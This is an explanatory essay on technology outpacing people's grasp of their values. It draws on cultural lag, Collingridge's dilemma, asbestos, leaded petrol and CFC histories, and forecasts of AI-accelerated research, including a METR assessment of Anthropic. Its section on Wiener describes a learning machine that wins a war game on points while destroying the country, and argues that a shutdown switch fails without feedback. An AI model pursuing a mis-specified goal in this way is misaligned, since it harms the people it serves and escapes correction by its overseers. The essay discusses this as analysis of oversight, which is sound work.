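# Will technology change faster than people can understand what their values lead to, and can AI help?

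## What does it mean for technology to outpace our understanding of our values?

Technology outpaces people's understanding of their values when people gain a new power before they have worked out how using it will affect what they care about. "Values" here means what people care about for its own sake, such as health, freedom or their children's future, and the principles they use to judge outcomes. Sociologists, philosophers and mathematicians have warned of this mismatch for about a century. Some thought it could end in catastrophe, since a society might do something irreversible before it understands the consequences. Artificial intelligence (AI) may speed technology up further, but it may also help people think the consequences through.

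The car is an everyday example. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that in 1908 people could still have easily changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could predict the polluted air, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Today those effects are well known, but cars are hard to change. Buyers in 1908 wanted a way to get around and did not want the dirty air that came with it.

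In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a "push-button war". The machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to train it on a war game instead. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might choose a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

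### Two ways of failing to understand

People who say they did not understand the consequences of a technology can mean two things. They may have failed to foresee what it would do to things they already valued. This is a factual failure. For example, people in 1908 already had moral reasons to object to poisoned air, but they did not know that cars would poison it. Or they may have known well enough what the technology would do, but not what their values required in a situation where they had never had to apply them. This is a failure of moral understanding, or a moral failure for short, though it does not imply that the people were wicked.

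The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that the atomic bomb had caused a moral failure. In his 1957 essay *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he observed that people class the bomb as a weapon, and so as a means to an end. Anders argued that a means disappears into its end, as a road disappears into its destination, but the bomb's effect is larger than any end it could serve, because it would destroy that end and the world in which people had ends. A government that keeps bombs to deter an attack does seem to be using them as a means to peace. Anders's answer, that nobody has ever made a thing solely in order not to use it, seems too hasty. Still, the bomb illustrates the moral failure, because officials could know its blast, fallout and death toll and still judge it by a rule that does not fit it. On a smaller scale, law has a similar problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*,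 an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that innovation can blur the legal categories on which existing regulation rests.

The phrase "consequences of our values" covers both what happens when people use a new technology to pursue what they value and what their values imply for cases they have not met before. Misunderstanding the first is a factual failure and misunderstanding the second is a moral one, and they need different remedies. A better forecast can correct the factual failure without correcting the moral one. It is also common for people to foresee a harm, agree that it is wrong, and do nothing because somebody profits from it, so better understanding would not solve every problem.

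### The timing condition

A failure of understanding need not matter much if people can put it right afterwards. Most learning works that way. The danger comes when they run out of time, and one can write this down as a condition. People are in time only if:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to agree and act < correction window*

The time to notice runs from the start of a problem until somebody sees that something is wrong. It is long when the harm comes late or is spread thinly across many people. Foresight can reduce this time to zero, and it lets people start on the other steps before the problem begins.

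The time to understand runs from the first alarm until people know what is causing the problem and what would fix it. If the failure is moral, it also includes the time they need to work out what they should want instead.

The time to agree and act covers arguing, legislating and making practical changes. It often begins late because, as Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, legislators and administrators often want evidence of harm before they act.

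The correction window is the time between when a problem starts and when undoing it becomes very hard or impossible. It can close in a moment, as when somebody launches a missile, or over decades, as when people rebuild a city around the car. In the slow cases, somebody has to judge what counts as "very hard". Anders believed that one window had closed permanently for nuclear weapons, because people would still know how to build bombs even if they dismantled every one.

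The following sections use "the gap" to mean the amount by which the three times combined exceed the window. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people take ten years to notice a problem, five to understand it and fifteen to agree and act, and that the window is twenty years. The gap is then ten years. Halving the time to understand the problem would only reduce the gap to seven and a half years, so help with one step may achieve little if another step is much slower. Adding the times together is a simplification, because steps can overlap, as when legislators start arguing while scientists are still investigating, and because people seldom know how long the window is until it has closed.

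### Cultural lag and the Promethean gap

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the mismatch its first well-known name, "cultural lag", in 1922. He distinguished material culture (machines, houses, raw materials) from "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to it. In modern times material culture usually changes first, and the adjustment may follow only years later. One of his examples was American forests. Cutting down trees freely made sense when a small population had more forest than it needed. The habit persisted after industry and population growth had made forests scarce, and Ogburn estimated that a conservation policy came at least 25 years late.

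His main example, industrial accidents, involves more of a moral question. Accidents killed roughly 25,000 American workers in 1913, and under the older liability laws an injured worker who wanted compensation generally had to sue. Ogburn thought it unjust to leave workers with losses that arose from the nature of modern industry, and he counted the years before states passed compensation laws as lag.

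The example also shows the theory's weak point. Measuring a lag requires knowing when the law should have changed, and that depends on what the observer thinks a good law would be. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the theory fared, recounts that critics attacked it as subjective and that it eventually declined, apart from a brief revival when atomic power arrived. The timing condition avoids part of this criticism because it compares a delay with a window rather than with an ideal date, but someone must still decide what counts as a problem.

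While Ogburn looked mostly at institutions and the groups within them, Anders looked at the mind. His "Promethean gap", named after the Titan who gave fire to humanity in Greek myth, is the distance between what people can make and what their other faculties can take in. Jason Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists the four forms of the gap that Anders described in a 1956 book: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the machine and the human body. Earlier generations had assumed that imagination outruns reality, but Anders thought the reverse had become true. He wrote that a person can repent of one killing and perhaps picture ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. Feeling therefore stops restraining people at the scale where they most need restraint. As a remedy, he proposed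 that people deliberately stretch their moral imagination, and he denied that politicians or generals had any special competence that excused everyone else from doing so.

Dawsey, writing for socialist readers, asks what becomes of class conflict if the problem is a weakness all humans share, and objects that Anders tends to separate technology from the capitalism that shapes it. This matters for the timing condition because, if a technology's owners delay its correction for their own gain, a better imagination may shorten the time people need to understand the technology but not the time they need to act.

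### Wiener's argument

Wiener disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was IBM's checkers program. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program adjusts those weights to fit the past games that ended in a win. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer.

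1. People may be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later. Nothing guarantees that they will do so in less time than the machine takes to act, or within any given number of years.
2. Over a limited range of tasks, machines work far faster than people. People may therefore grasp how a machine did its task only long after it has finished, even if the machine is no more intelligent than they are.
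3. So criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". To ward off disaster, human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance. Wiener compared the slow critic to a driver who reacts only when the car has already hit the wall.
4. The power to switch the machine off is not enough. People steer by feedback, and without information about what the machine is doing they will not know when to use the switch. A patient with ataxia has sound muscles and still cannot stand, because no signal tells the patient where the limbs are.
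5. The purpose that people put into a machine may differ from what they wish. A bottle factory set to maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped. If a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interfere, people "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really desire.

In this argument, disaster requires both a badly chosen purpose and people who understand it too slowly to correct it in time. Steps 1 to 4 give the timing condition for a single machine. Step 5 brings in values, but in a limited way, because Wiener treated the difficulty mainly as one of communication. His factory owner knows what he wants but has stated it badly, whereas in a moral failure the owner does not know what he wants.

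Wiener came closer to that deeper problem when he turned to science as a whole. Science moves so slowly compared with a person that fifty years of it are like a day in an individual's life. A scientist sees only a small part of where the work is leading and can only partly check whether it serves the ends he or she cares about. Wiener concluded that it is not always best to use new powers as fast as possible.

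Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal a few months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine is no genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having a will, so Samuel may well be right about that. It requires only that the programmer cannot work out the subsidiary intentions before the machine acts on them. Wiener also put much of the blame on people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

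### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, extended the problem from single machines to whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about or foresee those harms and are able to change the technology. His "dilemma of control" is that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

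Control is slow by then because other technologies have come to depend on this one, so changing it means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason. An innovation's benefits tend to come soon and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to come late and fall on everyone, so it gains defenders well before the case against it is clear. Collingridge also argued, as Genus and Stirling (2018) draw out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that competition between firms or nations narrows the options anyone considers, and that experts tied to a technology shield it from criticism.

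Collingridge argues that the time to notice and the correction window in the timing condition are linked. Harms become visible as a technology spreads, but that spread also closes the window. People therefore tend to notice a problem at about the time correcting it becomes expensive.

This is too strong if read as a strict dilemma. Croy objects that knowledge comes by degrees. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. New technologies also often do harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants, and regulators have controlled many such risks. The dilemma is most serious when the way a technology does harm is new. Collingridge's own advice was to stop relying on prediction and choose technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. But such flexibility costs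 money, and Croy replies that nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If Croy is right, people still need to predict harms, even if their early predictions are poor.

### What AI assistance could do

"AI assistance" means using AI systems to forecast, analyse, explain, advise or support discussion while people make the decisions. A ministry uses AI assistance when it reads an AI system's forecast and then chooses a rule itself, but not when it lets the system choose the rule. The table lists the kinds of assistance that might shorten each step.

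| Step | What people have to do | Assistance that might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spot a harm, or see it coming | Forecasts of a technology's effects; searches of health, environmental or market data for early signs; simulations; lists of ways in which a plan could go wrong |
| Understand the facts | Find the cause and a remedy | Reviews of research; causal models; comparisons of remedies; explanations for non-specialists |
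| Understand what values require | Apply old values to a new case, or revise them | Comparable cases; arguments on opposing sides; questions that expose a conflict between a principle and a judgement; vivid accounts of what an outcome would be like for those who live through it |
| Agree and act | Settle on a response and carry it out | Summaries of what large groups think; translation; proposals that opponents might both accept; draft rules; designs for a replacement technology |

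AI might also lengthen the correction window, for instance by helping engineers design products that are easy to withdraw. The time people spend checking the AI system's work has to be subtracted from any time it saves. This checking counts as part of the time to understand, because an AI adviser is itself a fast machine of the kind Wiener described.

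## How long have societies taken to understand and correct the harms of new technologies?

History gives some idea of how long the steps in the timing condition take. Much of the evidence comes from the European Environment Agency, a European Union body that supplies governments with environmental information. Its report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies of hazards to workers, the public and the environment, and a second volume in 2013 added more. For the first report, the agency asked experts when the first credible warning came, what regulators and others did about it, and what their action or inaction cost. According to the report's summing-up chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, years or decades passed between the warning and effective action in many of the cases, and more than a century in some.

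The European Environment Agency explains that it deliberately chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood by then, and that governments had once thought each one harmless. It also chose authors who had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole, and Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had worked for years in the US government to reduce workers' exposure to it.

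Such a collection can show how the correction of harmful technologies gets delayed, but not how often technologies turn out to be harmful or how long a typical correction takes, because it leaves out the harmless ones and nearly all the harms that people dealt with promptly. The dates of first warnings also need care, because an author looking back from a disaster can usually find somebody who worried early. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, date the first credible warning about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to 1897, but few people would say that governments should have restricted coal at the time because of it.

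### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and in 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, traces the response. In 1899 a London doctor saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The first British study of asbestos workers' health, in 1930, found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those who had done the work for 20 years or more. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought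 only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

Researchers discovered separately that asbestos causes cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had asked for the study, but its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year, after finding earlier exposure in all but two of the 47 cases they traced. Britain decided on a complete ban in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, they would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

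US health officials were warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. In the early 1920s, General Motors' chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, chose tetraethyl lead as an additive to stop the company's new engines from "knocking". Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. As Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Midgley assured the Surgeon General that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, but admitted that the company had no experimental data.

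In October 1924 five workers at one plant died within about a week, after hallucinations and other signs of poisoning, and New York banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 people, found no good grounds for a ban, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the lead additive's makers paid for all the research on it. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), 90 per cent of American petrol was leaded between 1930 and 1976.

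Things changed after 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their ancestors had before industry. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-down of lead in petrol. The car industry gave the agency some help, because General Motors had decided to fit catalytic converters, and lead ruins them. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

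Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were stable and less hazardous than the chemicals they replaced. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s. Nobody connected CFCs with the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, until Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy it. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977. Farman and his colleagues reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987. In March 1989, ministers in Brussels accepted that production had to end completely.

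People disagree about how well societies responded to ozone depletion. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* presents the Montreal Protocol as an immediate global response to a scientific warning. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credits the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

| Hazard | In use from | First credible warning | Action | Years before the warning | Years from warning to action |
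|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (lung scarring) | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 British dust rules; 1998 British ban | 19 | 33 to the rules, 100 to the ban |
| Asbestos (mesothelioma) | 1879 | 1960 | 1998 British ban | 81 | 38 |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1923 | 1922 | 1973 phase-down | None | 51 |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1987 Montreal Protocol | About 40 | 13 |

### Two disputed cases

Nobody can yet fill in such a row for social media and adolescents. Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 and over in 2006. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that the evidence was not good enough to call social media safe for children, and in December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on the major platforms. Researchers still disagree about cause and effect. Teenagers who use the platforms heavily tend to report worse mental health, but part of the reason may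 be that unhappy teenagers spend more time on them. Australia acted about 19 years after any harm could have begun, but this counts as a delay only if the platforms do serious harm. Part of the dispute is about values, since parents who agree about the risk may still disagree about how much freedom a 15-year-old should have.

In a similar dispute over mobile phones, the European Environment Agency warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 of a possible risk of head cancers, particularly in young people. Needleman and Gee likened the assurances that phones were safe to Midgley's about lead. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain tumours, even after ten years of use. So people who know the history of late lessons well can still raise what looks like a false alarm, and the clear division in the table could only be drawn in hindsight.

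### Delays in knowing and delays in acting

In the table, the delay in knowing runs from a technology's first use to the first credible warning, and the delay in acting runs from that warning to a remedy. For CFCs before 1974, the delay was almost entirely in knowing, because nobody had even thought of an ozone hole. For leaded petrol, it was mostly in acting.

Better foresight directly shortens only the time it takes to learn about a harm. In 1922, the US government would have learned from a good forecast roughly what the chemistry professor told it. The director of the European Environment Agency wrote in the preface to the first report that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

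The reasons for not acting were often commercial. Asbestos was cheap because its price left out the cost of the disease, which fell on workers, their families and the health service. Turner Brothers' profits reached almost £9 million in 1965, and workers who needed their jobs also had reason to keep the factories open. The manufacturer of the lead additive won the right to comment on and approve the government's Bureau of Mines reports before publication, and had the Bureau write "ethyl" instead of "lead". Henderson called for an unbiased investigation and soon lost his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil. Four decades later, Patterson lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

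Some of the delay after a warning is time people need to understand the problem, rather than bad faith. Deane's report gave good reason to investigate, but it did not establish how much dust was dangerous, and nobody then knew about the cancers. People needed some of the 33 years before the first dust rules to learn more, but most of those years went unused. Deane had pointed out in 1898 that only comparative death statistics would give convincing proof. The methods for such a study existed, but nobody carried one out for decades.

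The two delays can also prolong each other. A company that controls the research on its own product can keep everyone else ignorant, as the makers of leaded petrol did until the 1960s. Governments can do the same by not looking for evidence. *Twelve late lessons* describes how British ministers and officials reassured the public about BSE, or "mad cow disease", by citing an absence of evidence when nobody was looking for any.

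Information can therefore help with a delay in acting, though less directly. *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes "societal ignorance", when nobody knows, from "institutional ignorance", when somebody knows but the people making the decision do not. Most of the agency's cases involved the second kind. Days before the 1925 conference, the US Department of Commerce had a report showing that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used different anti-knock additives, mostly alcohol blends, but it did not release the report. Midgley, who had praised alcohol fuel to his fellow engineers in 1921, was by then telling the public that lead had no substitute. A health official with that report would have had a much stronger case, without any new science.

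Regulators did not always have to wait for proof. The 1973 phase-down of lead in gasoline came six years before Needleman published a study linking lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence. An appeals court upheld the rule on the principle that precautionary regulation should come before the harm.

### Prompt action and false alarms

Some warnings have led to quick action. In September 1854 the London physician John Snow found that nearly all of the first 83 people to die in a local cholera outbreak had drunk from one street pump. He recommended removing its handle, and the authorities did so the next day, although most medical experts believed that cholera travelled through the air. Robert Koch announced the discovery of the bacterium responsible thirty years later. Snow's case was favourable because cholera kills within hours or days, cleaner piped water was available nearby,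 and removing the handle by mistake would have done little more than annoy some residents. The outbreak was already declining when the handle was removed.

The European Environment Agency lists later examples from the United States besides the aerosol ban. In the early 1970s American regulators kept meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease related to BSE, out of human and animal food, which may have helped the country avoid BSE. They first moved to ban the hormone DES as a growth promoter in beef in 1972 and had a lasting ban by 1979, eight years before Europe banned it. A list like this probably understates how often prevention works, because harms that never happened leave no victims to count.

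Acting early also means sometimes acting against a danger that doesn't exist. The agency's first report contained no such cases, as its editors had invited industry representatives to propose some but no suitable example emerged. For the second report, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

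| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Somebody raised an alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 |

The four confirmed cases were a US decision in 1971 to plant extra corn against a blight that did far less damage than expected, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, US regulators' long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. Only saccharin and irradiation involved the supposed dangers of a technology. The vaccination campaign did the most damage. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

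Hansen and Tickner's counts support a weaker claim than their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Critics chose the 88 cases, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in all, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. Critics presumably chose their best examples, though, so their case is weaker because so few held up. But Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the analysis label many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that food regulators permit. The definition also leaves out harm that a false alarm causes without leading to regulation. The table lists the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as an unregulated alarm, yet the scare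 led British parents to leave their children unvaccinated.

### The case for trial and error

A sceptic could accept these dates and still doubt that people need much foresight. On this view, societies manage by trial and error, putting a technology to use, discovering its faults and repairing them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Hansen and Tickner cite among the critics of precaution, was the best-known defender of this approach.

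Some of this history supports the sceptic. Nobody in the 1930s could have predicted the ozone hole by thinking more carefully about refrigerators. Caution can also lead to deaths. Theatre fires killed more than 2,000 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and an author in 1919 claimed that asbestos insulation could have saved 95 per cent of them. That figure is doubtful, but asbestos did protect people from fire. Governments also eventually acted in all three main cases, and none of the cases ended in the collapse of a society.

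But trial and error works only if people can see the error, trace it to its cause and undo it. *Twelve late lessons* finds that in many of the cases, people tacitly assumed that any serious problem would become apparent in time to correct it. Three kinds of harm make that assumption unsafe.

One is delayed harm. British deaths from mesothelioma were expected to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did. Delay also makes the results of the trial hard to interpret, a problem that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". When workers fell ill from dust they had breathed 20 years before, the factories had usually become cleaner, and managers could say that present conditions were safe. Nobody could refute them for another 20 years, and by then conditions had changed again and managers could repeat the claim. In 1925 Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the lead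 additive's manufacturer, made a cruder version of this mistake when he argued that 27 months of public use would already have exposed any danger.

Global harm creates a different difficulty, because it leaves no unaffected people to compare the victims with. Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist the lead industry relied on, looked for people free of industrial lead in a remote farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in them too, and concluded that it was natural and harmless at such levels. But the contamination had reached the village too. Patterson had to study ancient mummies and Greenland ice to find out what lead levels had been in an unpolluted world.

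People cannot undo some harms. The damage lead does to a child's brain is mostly permanent, and lead stays in soil long after cars stop burning leaded fuel. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long that in 2001, despite the Montreal Protocol, the agency still expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years. In such cases people can learn from their error and stop adding to the harm, but only later generations get the full benefit.

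The absence of a catastrophe from the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a society destroyed by its own mistake could not have documented it afterward. These histories do not show that such a mistake is likely, either. They concern harms that killed or injured many people but left governments and scientists able to respond, so they are better evidence of how slowly societies correct harms than of how likely a disaster is.

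*Twelve late lessons* offers a partial solution for people who cannot predict what a technology will do. They can often predict how hard its effects would be to reverse. CFCs were artificial, lasted a long time and would spread around the planet, and chemists knew enough about their persistence at the outset to see that any problem would take many years to go away. Trial and error remains a sensible policy for products that lack these traits. Checking for these traits in the 1930s would have meant treating the stability of CFCs, one of the main reasons people thought them safe, as a warning sign.

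## Will AI speed up technology beyond what people can follow?

Societies took decades to deal with asbestos and leaded petrol when technology was changing at a twentieth-century pace. If AI speeds up that change, people may have less time for each problem and more problems to deal with at once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI does much of the research, which greatly speeds up progress in AI and other technology. Sceptics reply that people adopt new technologies slowly, however fast researchers invent them, so there will be time to adapt.

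Part of the disagreement comes from treating the speeds of AI research, invention in general, and social change as one. It helps to consider them separately, because AI research can speed up while drug development and engineering do not, and inventions of every kind can accumulate while most people live and work much as before.

### The argument for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that more researchers generally produce more technology, but the world's human research effort grows by only about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, can grow much faster. Each year, AI companies acquire about 2.5 times as much computing power for running their models, and the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late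 2022, initially cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.

Multiplying 2.5 by 10 gives about 25-fold growth per year. A company that can run 1,000 AI researchers one year could run 25,000 the next, even if the models got no smarter.

Growing 25-fold a year means growing by 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the human rate of 4 per cent. This compares growth rates, not amounts of research. While AI systems do only a tiny share of the world's research, even very fast growth in their work barely changes the total. The total rises sharply once AI reaches parity, the point at which AI systems together do as much of the thinking in research as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. One more year of 25-fold growth would then add the equivalent of 240 million researchers.

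Progress does not rise in proportion to effort, however. Economists often write the relationship like this:

*growth rate of technology = c × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β*

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β is above 0, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first and each further advance takes more work. Using a model of this type, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold rise in total research effort over that decade. This number matches the ratio of growth rates only by coincidence. The table compares that requirement with their projections for the decade after parity.

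| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | 1.04x | 1.5x |
| Needed for a century in a decade | about 2x | 600x |
| Needed, with an allowance for slow experiments | about 2.5x | 10,000x |
| AI research effort, cautious projection | 5x | 10 million x |
| AI research effort, aggressive projection | 25x | 100 trillion x |

The cautious projection assumes that by the time of parity companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, that other trends slow by about 30 per cent, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement.

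### What the conclusion depends on

The 25-fold figure isn't essential to the argument, since growth of 2.5 times a year would be enough even with the allowance for experiments. This helps the argument because the underlying trends are uncertain. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse report one estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs grew by between 1.5 and 11.8 times a year from 2022 to 2024.

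Parity matters much more, because if AI systems can do nine-tenths of the thinking in research and people must do the rest, the supply of people still limits how much research gets done. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. They point to how quickly models have improved on tests. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later they outscored experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such tests are a poor stand-in for research, in which people have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results.

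The argument also works only if faster thinking can make up for slow experiments. Suppose a project takes two years, one spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. Instantaneous thinking would only halve the time. To finish ten times as fast, the researchers would also have to cut the waiting to about ten weeks, but in a drug trial the wait depends largely on how long patients' bodies take to respond.

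MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance very quickly even if particle physics advanced slowly. Researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could also get more out of each experiment, learn more from old data and replace some tests with simulations. Because experiments would be so valuable, people would then build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots.

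These replies make a large speed-up plausible, but the tenfold allowance in the table is a guess. If some steps cannot go faster at all, extra thinking cannot make up for the time they take. The replies also suggest that "a century in a decade" could mean uneven progress. A decade with a hundred years' worth of mathematics and software but only fifteen years' worth of medicine and energy would not be like the twentieth century sped up evenly, but it could still bring more change than legislators could keep up with.

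### Why people would not speed up too

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

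Even if AI sped up technology, people would still need as long as before to read, argue, learn and change their minds. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, the same history would happen faster. Many institutions also run on fixed timetables. In 2020 a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. To illustrate this mismatch, they offer a second picture, in which the twentieth century takes its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

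Faster technology can shorten the time available to correct a mistake without shortening the time it takes to discover the harm and respond. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol would bring as much new technology as 130 years do now. Mesothelioma would still take decades to develop after a worker breathed in asbestos. People could adopt a new material with a similar delay, use it widely and replace it several times over before the first victim fell ill.

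The window would not always shrink tenfold. When it closes because people rebuild their cities around a technology, as they did with the car, it closes only as fast as they can build. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to eventually speed up construction too, but that is a separate claim that depends on robots being cheap and dexterous. They also don't say that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress. It could bring cures and wealth sooner. AI advisers might also shorten some of the human steps, although MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every decision can wait for such advisers.

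### Is AI research accelerating?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

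The main published measurement uses an index that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to findings quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. METR tentatively estimated AI's share at about 80 per cent, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

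The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and work that is harder to judge may have sped up less.

Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this material could help other developers go faster. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing the details would increase the danger.

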